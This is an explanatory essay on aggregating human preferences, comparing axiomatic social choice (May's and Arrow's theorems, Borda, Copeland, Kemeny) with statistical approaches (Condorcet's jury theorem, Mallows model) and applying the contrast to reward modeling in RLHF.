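# Axiomatic and statistical approaches to aggregating human preferences

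## What is being aggregated, and what could make the result right?

Preference aggregation is the combination of several people's judgements into one collective result. Elections do this with ballots, hiring committees do it through discussion, and AI companies do it with the opinions of people they pay to compare a chatbot's answers. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who disagreed about how to choose among more than two candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes their disagreement as still unsettled.

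Different methods of combining the same ballots often produce different results, so anyone who proposes a method needs to justify it. The axiomatic approach justifies a method by showing that it meets conditions any acceptable method should meet, such as giving every voter the same weight or never overriding a unanimous preference. The statistical approach assumes that a correct answer exists and that each ballot is an error-prone attempt at it, and justifies a method by showing that the method is likely to find that answer.

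### Five ballots and three rules

*Alternatives* are the things being ranked, such as candidates, medical treatments or a chatbot's responses to one question, and *voters* are the people who rank them. A *ranking* orders all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties or cycles. A *profile* lists every voter's ranking. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns a collective result, which can be a winner, a full ranking or a score for each alternative.

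Suppose three of five voters rank three alternatives a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a.

Suppose three out of five voters prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*, and all five prefer *b* to *c*. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparisons. In this example, the Condorcet winner is *a*.

Majorities don't always line up this neatly. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, a second ranks b, c, a, and a third ranks c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but the majorities run in a circle, known as a *Condorcet cycle*. A usable rule has to return a result on every profile, including those with cycles, so it cannot always follow the majority on every pair. Three such rules matter for what follows.

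The *Copeland rule* ranks alternatives by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. In the five-voter profile, a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, so the ranking is a, b, c.

The *Kemeny rule* chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, where each pair that a voter orders the other way counts as one disagreement. The ranking a, b, c has four disagreements, because the three majority voters agree with it on every pair and the other two each disagree on two pairs (they put both b and c above a). The ranking b, a, c has five, because three voters disagree with placing b above a and two disagree with placing a above c. The remaining four rankings each have more than five, so the Kemeny rule also returns a, b, c.

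Under the *Borda rule*, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it. With three alternatives, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Here a gets 6 points, all from the majority; b gets 7, from three second places and two first places; and c gets 2. The Borda ranking is therefore b, a, c, which puts the Condorcet winner, a, second.

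Borda and Copeland disagree here because Borda counts the size of each victory, whereas Copeland counts only who won. An alternative's Borda score is also the sum of its votes over all its pairwise contests, which for b is 2 against a and 5 against c. Under Copeland, b's 5 to 0 win over c counts the same as a 3 to 2 win would. Condorcet's supporters see no reason why votes against c should help b beat a when a majority prefers a to b. Borda's supporters reply that two of the five voters rank a last and none rank b last.

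Small examples in which voting rules disagree are easy to find. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives one with 23 voters and three alternatives, where three well-known rules each put a different alternative first. Because the choice of rule can settle the outcome, it matters what sort of reason could favour one rule over another.

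### Five doctors, five residents

Suppose that the five voters are doctors and that a, b and c are treatments for the same disease. Each doctor ranks the treatments by how many patients they think each one cures. The correct ranking is a *ground truth*, a fact that does not depend on how the doctors vote and that a large enough clinical trial would reveal. At least two of the doctors are wrong, since the five gave two incompatible rankings.

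What we can infer about the truth from the ballots depends on how doctors err, and an assumption about how they err is called a *noise model*. In Condorcet's noise model, the simplest, each voter orders each pair correctly with some fixed probability above one half, independently of everything else. The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the ranking that, if true, would make the observed votes most probable. Each disagreement between a ballot and the supposed true ranking makes the observed votes less probable, so the estimate is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, recount that Condorcet solved the problem for two and three alternatives and that Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later.

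Here is how the example comes out if all six rankings were equally likely before anybody voted.

| Possible true ranking | Disagreements with the five ballots | Its probability if doctors get 55% of pairs right | Its probability if doctors get 70% of pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 29% | 61% |
| b, a, c | 5 | 24% | 26% |
| b, c, a | 6 | 20% | 11% |
| a, c, b | 9 | 11% | 1% |
| c, a, b | 10 | 9% | under 1% |
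| c, b, a | 11 | 7% | under 1% |

The most likely ranking is a, b, c in both columns. But a hospital that can stock only one treatment just needs to know which is best, so it should add up the probabilities of the rankings that put the same treatment first. With fairly good doctors, a is ahead, 62% to 37%. With doctors who are barely better than chance, b is ahead, 44% to 40%. The lead changes when doctors order about 59% of pairs correctly. This is an example of another result of Young's, which *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarises: when the noise is high enough, the Borda winner is the maximum likelihood estimate of the best alternative, even though Kemeny still gives the most likely ranking. So even when there is a truth to find, the right rule depends on what people want to know and how reliable the voters are, and it can be calculated once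 both are specified.

Now suppose the same five ballots come from five residents who share one small park. Alternative a is a football pitch, b is a garden and c is a dog run. Three residents want the pitch, would settle for the garden, and like the dog run least. Two want the garden, would settle for the dog run, and dread the pitch. Each resident knows what he or she would enjoy. Their rankings are *heterogeneous preferences*, which means that they differ because people's values or interests differ, and would still differ if nobody erred.

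It is unclear what would make "pitch, garden, dog run" the correct ranking here, and no trial could show that it is. Asking the residents again, more carefully, would give a better record of what each of them wants, but it would only confirm that they disagree. The 59% threshold has no counterpart either, because there is nothing for the residents to be 59% accurate about.

The two cases come apart in several practical ways:

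- A doctor who learns that most colleagues disagree has some reason to think again. A resident who loses the vote has no reason to start liking football.
- If two of the doctors learned their ranking from the same textbook, their ballots are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. If two residents picked up their love of gardens from the same grandmother, they are still two people with a claim on the park.
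- A doctor with a better record of diagnosis should probably count for more. It's hard to say what would entitle one resident to count for more than another.

The remaining disagreement in the park is about fairness. The three can point out that they are a majority, and the two that the garden leaves nobody with their worst outcome, while the pitch leaves them both with it. People can weigh these reasons, but neither is evidence about a fact that the voters were trying to report.

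### Two standards for a rule

The axiomatic approach starts from cases like the park. Researchers state exactly what any reasonable rule must do, and check whether each rule does it on every possible profile. Each requirement is called an *axiom*. *Pareto optimality*, for instance, requires that if every voter prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. In the example, the garden must therefore rank above the dog run, as it does under Borda, Copeland and Kemeny. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. Here that ranking is a, b, c, and Borda returns a different one, so the five ballots are enough to show that Borda violates the axiom. On this view, which political theorists call proceduralism, the procedure justifies the outcome, and nobody has to judge whether the outcome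 is true. A well-known difficulty is that some short lists of attractive axioms are impossible to satisfy together, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951.

The statistical approach assumes a ground truth and a noise model, and judges a rule by how well it recovers the truth from the votes. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, quoted in *Voting Methods*, held that this reading of voting requires a standard of correctness independent of the votes, votes that express beliefs about what meets that standard rather than personal preferences, and voters who treat each other's votes as evidence. When these conditions hold, a large group has a great advantage. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters who are each slightly better than chance becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When the conditions fail, a maximum likelihood estimate is still easy to compute,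 and part of the danger is that the formula returns a ranking even if there was nothing to estimate.

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) calls the axiomatic and statistical approaches "competing approaches", and researchers often treat them that way. Conitzer and Sandholm draw a slightly different distinction. On one view of voting, they write, preferences are idiosyncratic and the aim is a compromise that maximises the voters' combined welfare. On the other, votes are noisy estimates of a quality that exists before anybody votes. The first view is not quite the axiomatic approach, because maximising welfare is a different goal from either satisfying axioms or estimating the truth, and rankings don't show how strongly voters feel. But the distinction that matters here is the one between voters who want different things and voters who are wrong about the same thing.

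### How the question reaches AI training

After its initial training on internet text, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and its output may be useless or harmful. Developers change its behaviour in several further stages of training, one of which is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps.

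1. Developers train a model that can follow a user's instructions at all.
2. They collect comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. From many such choices the developers fit a function, usually itself a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The number should be higher for responses that annotators would prefer, including responses that no annotator has ever seen.
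3. They train the language model against that function. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more frequent. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The link between choices and scores in the second step is usually the *Bradley-Terry model*. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers a to b at

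P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable under this formula.

Reward modeling in RLHF follows the statistical approach throughout. The responses are the alternatives, the annotators are the voters, the Bradley-Terry formula is the noise model, and the fitted reward model is a maximum likelihood estimate. As Conitzer and colleagues observe, RLHF methods assume that a ground-truth reward function exists and that human preferences reflect it with some noise.

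The reward function takes a prompt and a response as input, with no information about who is judging them. When two annotators disagree about a pair of responses, they cannot both be right about which deserves the higher score, so the fitting procedure has to treat at least one judgment as noise, just as it would an accidental click. If annotators split 3 to 2 between two responses, and the scores are fitted to that pair alone, the majority's choice scores higher by the natural logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether the annotators are doctors judging which response has the right dosage or people who want different things from the same chatbot.

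The later training then acts on the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point of the third step as the model's original probability for each response, multiplied by the exponential of its score times a constant β, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β makes the training favour higher-scoring responses more strongly. Suppose the model initially gave the two responses equally often. After training, it gives the majority's response 60% of the time if β is 1, which happens to match the vote, 88% if β is 5, and 98% if β is 10. If the minority were mistaken, the higher percentages improve on the vote. If they merely wanted something else, the training has almost removed a 40% minority's preference from the model's behaviour without anyone deciding that it should.

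Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) generalize this argument in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They say that maximum likelihood estimation fits a setting in which people's preferences are noisy estimates of a common ground truth and the aim is to learn that truth as accurately as possible. But in AI alignment, individuals can have "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". They argue that where preferences truly differ, the axiomatic approach may be more suitable, and a reward model should be held to the same standards as any voting rule.

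The claim is deliberately modest ("may be"), and it rests on a premise about annotators that Ge and colleagues assert but do not measure. It is unclear how much of the disagreement in a real set of comparisons is like the doctors' and how much is like the residents'. Halpern and colleagues grant that the usual method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But Lambert's account of current practice gives some reason to think that a large share of the disagreement is like the residents'. Developers now train directly against software checks when an answer can be checked that way, as in much of mathematics. RLHF has become the main tool for what is left, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some of it is still factual, though. An annotator who compares two answers to a medical question may be judging the dosage,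 the tone or both, and the data record only which answer the annotator chose.

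## How does the axiomatic approach judge an aggregation rule?

Until the middle of the twentieth century, people who studied voting mostly examined the properties of one procedure at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits Arrow with starting from the properties, or axioms, instead and asking which procedures have them. Some theorems of this kind show that a rule satisfies an axiom, or give a preference profile on which the rule violates it. Others prove that exactly one rule satisfies a whole list of axioms, so anyone who accepts the list has to accept the rule. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule satisfies the whole list, so anyone who accepted it has to give up at least one axiom.

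### Two alternatives

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved the best-known theorem that singles out one rule. Suppose there are only two alternatives, a and b. Each voter votes for a, votes for b or abstains, and the rule declares a winner or a tie. May imposed three conditions on the rule.

- *Anonymity*: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same. This excludes giving the chair of a committee two votes.
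- *Neutrality*: if every voter swaps a and b on the ballot, the result swaps too. This excludes requiring a two-thirds majority to replace the status quo.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if a voter changes his or her ballot in favour of a, the result never moves against a, and if a and b were tied, a now wins. This excludes declaring a tie whenever neither side has two thirds of the votes.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all three conditions. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, swapping a and b on every ballot leaves them equal, so a rule that named a the winner would also have to name b. The result must therefore be a tie. If a has more votes than b, there would be a tie if a's surplus supporters abstained. If they then voted for a one at a time, the first vote would break the tie in favour of a, and the later votes could not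 undo that.

Nearly all voting rules in common use reduce to majority rule when there are two alternatives, and so do Borda, Copeland and Kemeny. These rules can give different results when there are three or more alternatives.

### A third alternative

Majority rule can be extended to three or more alternatives by applying it to every pair, but this can produce a Condorcet cycle. For example, if voter 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. If every ranking were equally likely, about 9% of large electorates choosing among three alternatives would have a cycle. Cycles are much rarer in real elections.

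Under anonymity and neutrality, a rule must return a three-way tie on these three ballots. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a gives the same three ballots, cast by different voters. So if the rule placed a above b, it would also have to place b above c and c above a, which is not a ranking.

Another axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that if each voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective result also orders them the same way in both. In the cycle, a and b tie although two of the three voters prefer a. Under independence and anonymity, they must then tie on every profile where two of the three voters prefer a, and by neutrality also where only one does. But if one voter prefers a and a second switches to preferring a, positive responsiveness requires the tie to break in favor of a. No rule can therefore satisfy both May's conditions and independence,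 even for three voters and three alternatives.

### Arrow's theorem

One might suspect that May's conditions are too demanding for three alternatives. Arrow had already shown in 1951 that far weaker ones fail too. In their modern form his conditions are these:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts every possible profile.
2. *Social ordering*: the rule always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
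3. *Pareto optimality*: the collective ranking respects every unanimous preference.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, as above.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose preference for any x over any y always puts x above y in the collective ranking, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions. These conditions no longer include neutrality, and instead of anonymity they require only that no voter be a dictator.

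The proof takes any rule that satisfies the first four conditions and finds its dictator. The version here follows one by the economist Amartya Sen, which Goldman (1998), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, reproduces. (Arrow also let voters be indifferent between alternatives. Leaving that out shortens the proof and does not change the conclusion.)

A group of voters is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group does. A group *wins a clash* for x over y if all its members prefer x, everyone else prefers y, and the collective ranking puts x above y. By independence, a group that wins one clash for x over y wins every clash for x over y, because the other alternatives cannot affect the outcome.

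**Step 1 shows that a group that wins a clash over one pair is decisive for every pair.** Suppose a group wins a clash for a over b. Take any profile in which its members all prefer a to c, however outsiders order the two. Now rearrange the ballots without changing anyone's order of a and c: members place b between a and c, and outsiders move b to the top. The members win the clash over a and b, so a finishes above b. Everyone prefers b to c, so by Pareto optimality b finishes above c, and therefore a finishes above c. Since nobody's order of a and c changed, independence gives the same result on the original profile, so the group is decisive for a over c. A mirror-image argument, in which members place a between c and b and outsiders move a to the bottom, makes the group decisive for c over b. Repeating these two arguments shows that the group is decisive for every pair.

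**Step 2: a decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.** Split the group into two parts and consider this profile:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | a, b, c |
| Second part of the group | b, c, a |
| Everyone else | c, a, b |

This is the Condorcet cycle again, with groups in place of single voters. The whole decisive group prefers b to c, so b finishes above c. If a also finishes above c, the first part of the group has prevailed even though everyone else prefers c to a, so it is decisive by Step 1. Otherwise, b finishes above a even though only the second part prefers b to a, so the second part is decisive by Step 1.

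**Step 3: shrinking to one person.** By Pareto optimality, the group of all voters is decisive. Applying Step 2 repeatedly gives smaller and smaller decisive groups. Because the number of voters is finite, this ends with a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Piggins (2017) points out in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that the first step of the proof needs only strict collective preferences to be transitive. The second step also needs a condition on ties, that if b is above c, and c is tied with a, then b is above a. Weakening the requirements on the collective ranking by dropping this condition avoids a dictator, but few people would consider the result a solution, because the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that it leaves only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group imposes whatever strict preferences its members share, and each member can veto any strict preference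 that he or she opposes.

### Independence and the five residents

Most of the argument about Arrow's theorem concerns independence. In the park example, Borda gave the garden (b) 7 points, the football pitch (a) 6 and the dog run (c) 2. Suppose the council cannot legally build a dog run and strikes c from the ballots. Three residents now rank a above b and two rank b above a, so Borda gives a 3 points and b 2. Removing an option that nobody ranked first has changed the winner from the garden to the pitch.

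Arrow's axiom compares two profiles over the same alternatives, but removing c changes the set of alternatives. The example fits the axiom if all three alternatives remain and the two garden supporters move the dog run from second place to last, so that their ballots read b, a, c. Borda then gives a 8 points and b 7, which reverses the collective order of a and b even though every resident ranks the two as before. Arrow himself seems to have confused removing an alternative with changing preferences. He motivated the axiom with a candidate who dies after the polls close, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a death removes a candidate without changing anyone's preferences.

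Copeland and Kemeny place the pitch first with or without the dog run, but they violate independence on other profiles, as Arrow's theorem guarantees. In the three-voter cycle, Copeland returns a three-way tie. If voter 2 changes their ranking from b, c, a to b, a, c, Copeland returns a, b, c. This moves a ahead of b, although no voter has changed their relative order.

The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) gives an example loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries. 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump; and 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio. Under plurality rule, Rubio splits the vote against Trump, who wins with the most first places even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him.

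The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" covers too much. Whether Americans in 2000 preferred Gore to Bush should not depend on their opinion of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Arrow's axiom excludes opinions about him as well. Such opinions could help indicate how strongly voters prefer one option to another. In the residents' vote, the two garden supporters ranked the dog run between the garden and the pitch, which is some evidence that they much prefer the garden to the pitch.

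### Ways out of the impossibility

Arrow requires a rule to handle every conceivable profile, but in some decisions many profiles will never occur. Suppose a town is choosing its library's closing time, and each resident likes a time less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Preferences like these, which decline on both sides of a favourite when the alternatives are arranged along a line, are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, pairwise majorities never cycle, and the winner is the median voter's favourite. That favourite beats any later closing time because the median voter and everyone with an earlier favourite prefer it, and together they form a majority. The same argument applies in the other direction. If a rule only has to handle a suitably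 varied set of such profiles, pairwise majority rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

When preferences over three alternatives are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one last. Each alternative in the Condorcet cycle is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of them on a line makes the cycle single-peaked. In the park example, nobody ranks the garden last, and the five ballots are single-peaked with the garden in the middle. The median resident's favourite is the pitch.

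The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that group deliberation can bring preferences closer to this pattern, but it will not do so for every subject. People who agree that the argument is about closing times may still disagree about noise, cost and staffing, and then the alternatives no longer lie on one line.

**Weakening independence.** Maskin keeps the unrestricted domain but relaxes independence so that a rule can respond to how strongly people feel. His version requires two profiles to give x and y the same collective order only if each voter both orders them the same way in the two profiles and ranks the same number of alternatives between them. When the garden supporters moved the dog run to last place, that number fell from one to zero, so the weaker condition allows Borda's reversal. Plurality rule still violates it, because no voter ranks Rubio between Kasich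 and Trump.

He justifies this by imagining an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes the alternatives, so that any assignment of preference strengths to them is as likely as the same assignment with the names shuffled. For this observer, the expected gap between x and y is larger when a voter ranks z between them than when the voter ranks z above or below both.

Maskin then proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker independence along with unrestricted domain, May's three conditions, continuity, and a mild consistency requirement. Consistency here means that if separate groups of voters would all produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also come top when they vote together. The core of the proof can be seen in profiles that contain only the three ballots in the cycle. With a third of the voters on each ballot, anonymity and neutrality force a tie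 between a and b. Voters with a, b, c and voters with c, a, b both place a directly above b, so under the weaker independence only their combined share affects how a and b are ranked. Since a and b tie when that share is two thirds, positive responsiveness implies that a finishes above b exactly when the share is larger. One voter who ranks b two places above a therefore cancels two who rank a one place above b, as under Borda.

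The proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that limits how sensitive the rule is to small changes in preferences. The consistency requirement is also necessary. Maskin describes a rule for three alternatives, by the mathematician Gabriel Gendler, that meets every other axiom but is not Borda.

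The larger difficulty is that independence can be weakened in more than one way. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken it differently, add five widely satisfied axioms, and arrive at Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majorities in each cycle and keeps the rest. The five residents' ballots contain no cycle, so Split Cycle selects the pitch, while Borda selects the garden. Both weakenings are reasonable, and it is hard to choose between them without first deciding how much strength of preference should matter. Maskin's inference about strength also holds only on average. Adding a slightly worse copy of the garden as an option would widen the apparent gap between garden and pitch on some ballots without changing how anyone feels. An axiom called independence of clones addresses this kind of problem.

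**Comparing welfare between people.** Arrow deliberately limited his rules to rankings, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Sen extended the framework so that each person reports a number for each alternative, and found that numbers alone do not remove the impossibility. Suppose the three pitch supporters give the pitch 10 and the garden 9, and the two garden supporters give the garden 10 and the pitch 0. The garden leads by 47 to 30. If the two garden supporters had instead used a scale of 0 to 1, giving the garden 1 and the pitch 0, the pitch would lead by 30 to 29. The totals are meaningful only if there is a fact about how one person's numbers compare with another's. If there is, a rule can maximise total welfare, or follow the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off.

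Verbal grades such as "good" and "poor" can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Ranking alternatives by their median grade satisfies his conditions, restated for grades, but only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If voters' thresholds for the grades may differ widely, a closely related impossibility result holds. Maskin doubts that stated strengths of preference are usable in any case. Offering a voter the choice between x and y tests a claim to prefer x, but no similar experiment tests a claim to prefer x strongly, and voters have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two alternatives.

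### Strategic voting

Voters can exaggerate in rankings too. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that take rankings and return a single winner. If at least three alternatives can win, then either one voter always gets his or her favourite among the possible winners, or some voter can sometimes get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking. In the park, if two of the pitch supporters falsely rank the garden last, its Borda score falls from 7 to 5 and the pitch wins with 6. Borda reportedly replied indignantly to this objection that his scheme was for honest people. Proofs of the theorem link vulnerability to strategic voting with violations of independence, and some defenders of that axiom rely on this link. Single-peaked preferences are again an exception. If the rule selects the median favourite, a voter who misreports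 can only leave the result unchanged or move it further from his or her own favourite.

### Where an axiom gets its authority

Proofs show what follows from the axioms but give no reason to accept them. Arrow called his own conditions "value judgments".

Most axioms start from intuitions about cases. When an example like the Trump primary produces a result that looks wrong, someone proposes an axiom that excludes it. Cases can also count against axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him, so he is never on the losing side. He therefore meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, even though he only follows others. Banning dictators makes more sense when the domain is unrestricted, meaning that the rule must handle every possible combination of preferences,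 because a dictator then prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

An axiom applies to every preference profile, but people have intuitions about at most a few of them. Each of Arrow's conditions looks harmless, yet his theorem proves that they cannot all hold, and intuition is little help in deciding which one to drop.

Fairness between people justifies some axioms better than others. It supports anonymity in the park example, where each resident has an equal claim, but not in the doctors example, where track records may differ. Neutrality concerns equal treatment of alternatives, so it needs a separate defence. Constitutions that require a supermajority for amendments violate neutrality by design.

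Fairness can even be a reason against independence. The economist Marc Fleurbaey considers Ann and Bob, who each have a basket of apples and oranges. The division is *envy-free* if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing how each of them ranks the actual division against the one with the baskets swapped. Independence forbids using that information to compare the actual division with a third, so a rule that favours envy-free divisions has to violate independence.

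The remaining possibility is that a rule binds people because they consented to it, preferably before they knew how the votes would fall. This matches Arrow's argument for an unrestricted domain, that people have to settle on a rule before they know one another's tastes. It also explains why a club that adopted Borda years ago has a reason to keep using it. But people can consent to a rule that violates any axiom on Arrow's list, so consent supports particular rules better than it supports axioms. And if the five residents have already seen the ballots, three will probably want Copeland and two will want Borda, so they will need another rule to choose between them.

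In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) study this second choice formally. Their method divides the voters at random into two groups and selects the rule whose results on the two groups agree most closely. They propose axioms for methods of this kind and prove that two axioms their method fails are each incompatible with the ones it satisfies, so impossibility results also apply to choosing a rule. Unanimous agreement on a rule would stop the regress, but majority agreement would leave open why majorities should decide.

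Fairness is therefore a good reason to require anonymity where people have equal claims, but a weak reason to require independence. For many of the other axioms, a theorist can at most show people what a list of axioms implies and ask whether they accept it.

None of these justifications requires a correct ranking of the alternatives. We check Pareto optimality by comparing a result with the ballots that produced it, and we check anonymity, neutrality and independence by comparing the results of different sets of ballots. We can do this without knowing whether the garden is better than the pitch, or whether that question has an answer. Someone who believes in moral facts might hold that there is a truth about which procedure is fair, but that truth would be about procedures, and voters need not be trying to report it in their ballots.

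Conversely, a rule can satisfy an axiom and still give the wrong answer. If all five doctors prefer a useless treatment to an effective one, Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank the useless one higher. Arrow's theorem applies to the doctors' ballots as much as to the residents', but it matters less to the hospital, which wants to find the treatment that cures the most patients and can drop any axiom that makes this harder.

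## How does the statistical approach judge an aggregation rule?

To calculate how likely a rule is to return the right answer, the hospital in the doctors example has to specify what it wants to find out, how doctors err, and how likely each answer was before anyone voted. Given these assumptions, each rule has a probability of being right, and at least one rule has the highest. So no impossibility result like Arrow's theorem can leave the hospital without a rule, but a rule that is best under one set of assumptions may do badly under another.

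### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published the first calculation of this kind in 1785, for a choice between two alternatives. He assumed that one alternative is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

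If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five voters is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98%.

Larger groups do better because adding two voters to a group with an odd number is more likely to correct a mistake than to introduce one. The new voters can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and they both vote against it. In that case, we can treat all but one of the original votes as cancelling out, so the remaining voter decides. The new voters correct a mistake if that voter is wrong and they are both right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They introduce a mistake if that voter is right and they are both wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half. The second conclusion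 follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half, as the number of voters grows.

Both arguments reverse when p is below one half. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of five voters is right about 32% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. A statistician who knew this could choose whichever alternative lost. But the ballots alone don't show whether p is above or below one half, so someone has to check earlier votes against the truth to find out.

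The same model gives the strength of the evidence in a particular vote. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, takes 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and split 55 to 45 in favour of a. This split is about 58 times more probable if a is correct than if b is. Each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 here, so a lead of ten votes multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Only the size of the lead matters, so a 55 to 45 vote is as strong as a vote of 10 to 0 or 5,005 to 4,995. But 10,000 independent voters who were each right 60% of the time would almost never split as evenly as 5,005 to 4,995. Such a vote is better evidence that the model is wrong than that a is correct, yet the formula still puts the chance that a is correct at 98%.

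It is also easy to confuse the chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant with the chance that a convicted defendant is innocent. Young imagines twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, who all vote to convict, and puts the chance that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand. That is the chance that all twelve would vote to convict an innocent defendant. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the vote, the chance that a defendant whom all twelve convict is innocent is about 1 in 131. Requiring unanimity protects innocent defendants very well, but these jurors would convict only about one guilty defendant in 460. Whether that is a good rule depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to release a guilty one.

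### When votes should count unequally

Some voters are better judges than others. Young describes a central bank whose five members vote on whether to raise interest rates. Two members have each been right about inflation 90% of the time, and the other three 60% of the time. If members err independently, the rule most likely to be right gives each member a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. Each stronger member's vote then counts about 5.4 times as much as a weaker member's. One strong member and two weak ones can outvote the other strong member and the remaining weak one.

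The weights raise the committee's accuracy from about 88% to about 93%. With equal votes, the committee is less accurate than one of its stronger members deciding alone. A member who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so that member's vote counts for the other side.

Beliefs held before the vote enter the calculation in the same way. If experience suggests a 90% probability that a is correct, this counts as much as an extra ballot for a from a colleague who is right 90% of the time. Alternative b then needs a six-vote lead among ordinary members to be more likely correct than a.

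Giving voters unequal weights violates anonymity, and favouring one alternative from the start violates neutrality. To a statistician, equal votes are best only when voters are equally accurate, and equal treatment of the alternatives is best only when there was no reason to favour one beforehand, so neither violation is an objection in itself.

### From two alternatives to a ranking

With three or more alternatives, a voter who judges each pair independently can produce a cycle. In the *Mallows model*, a voter whose judgements form a cycle discards them and starts again, until the judgements form a ranking. As a result, voters are more likely to order two alternatives correctly when they are further apart in the true ranking. With three treatments and p = 0.7, a doctor orders two neighbouring treatments correctly 70% of the time, and the best and worst treatments 81% of the time.

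The Mallows model leads to the Kemeny rule in four steps.

1. Suppose that the true ranking is R, and that a ballot disagrees with R on d pairs and agrees with it on the rest. Each agreement contributes a factor p to the probability of the ballot and each disagreement a factor 1 − p. The probability is therefore proportional to f^d, where f = (1 − p)/p. Since p is above one half, f lies between 0 and 1, and it is closer to 1 when voters are less reliable.
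2. The probabilities of all possible ballots must sum to 1, so divide f^d by a constant Z. This constant is the same for every true ranking, because renaming the alternatives turns any true ranking into any other.
3. Voters err independently, so multiply their probabilities. For n voters, the probability of the whole profile is f^D / Zⁿ, where D is the total number of pairwise disagreements between R and the ballots.
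4. Because f is less than 1, this probability is highest for the ranking with the smallest D, which is the Kemeny ranking.

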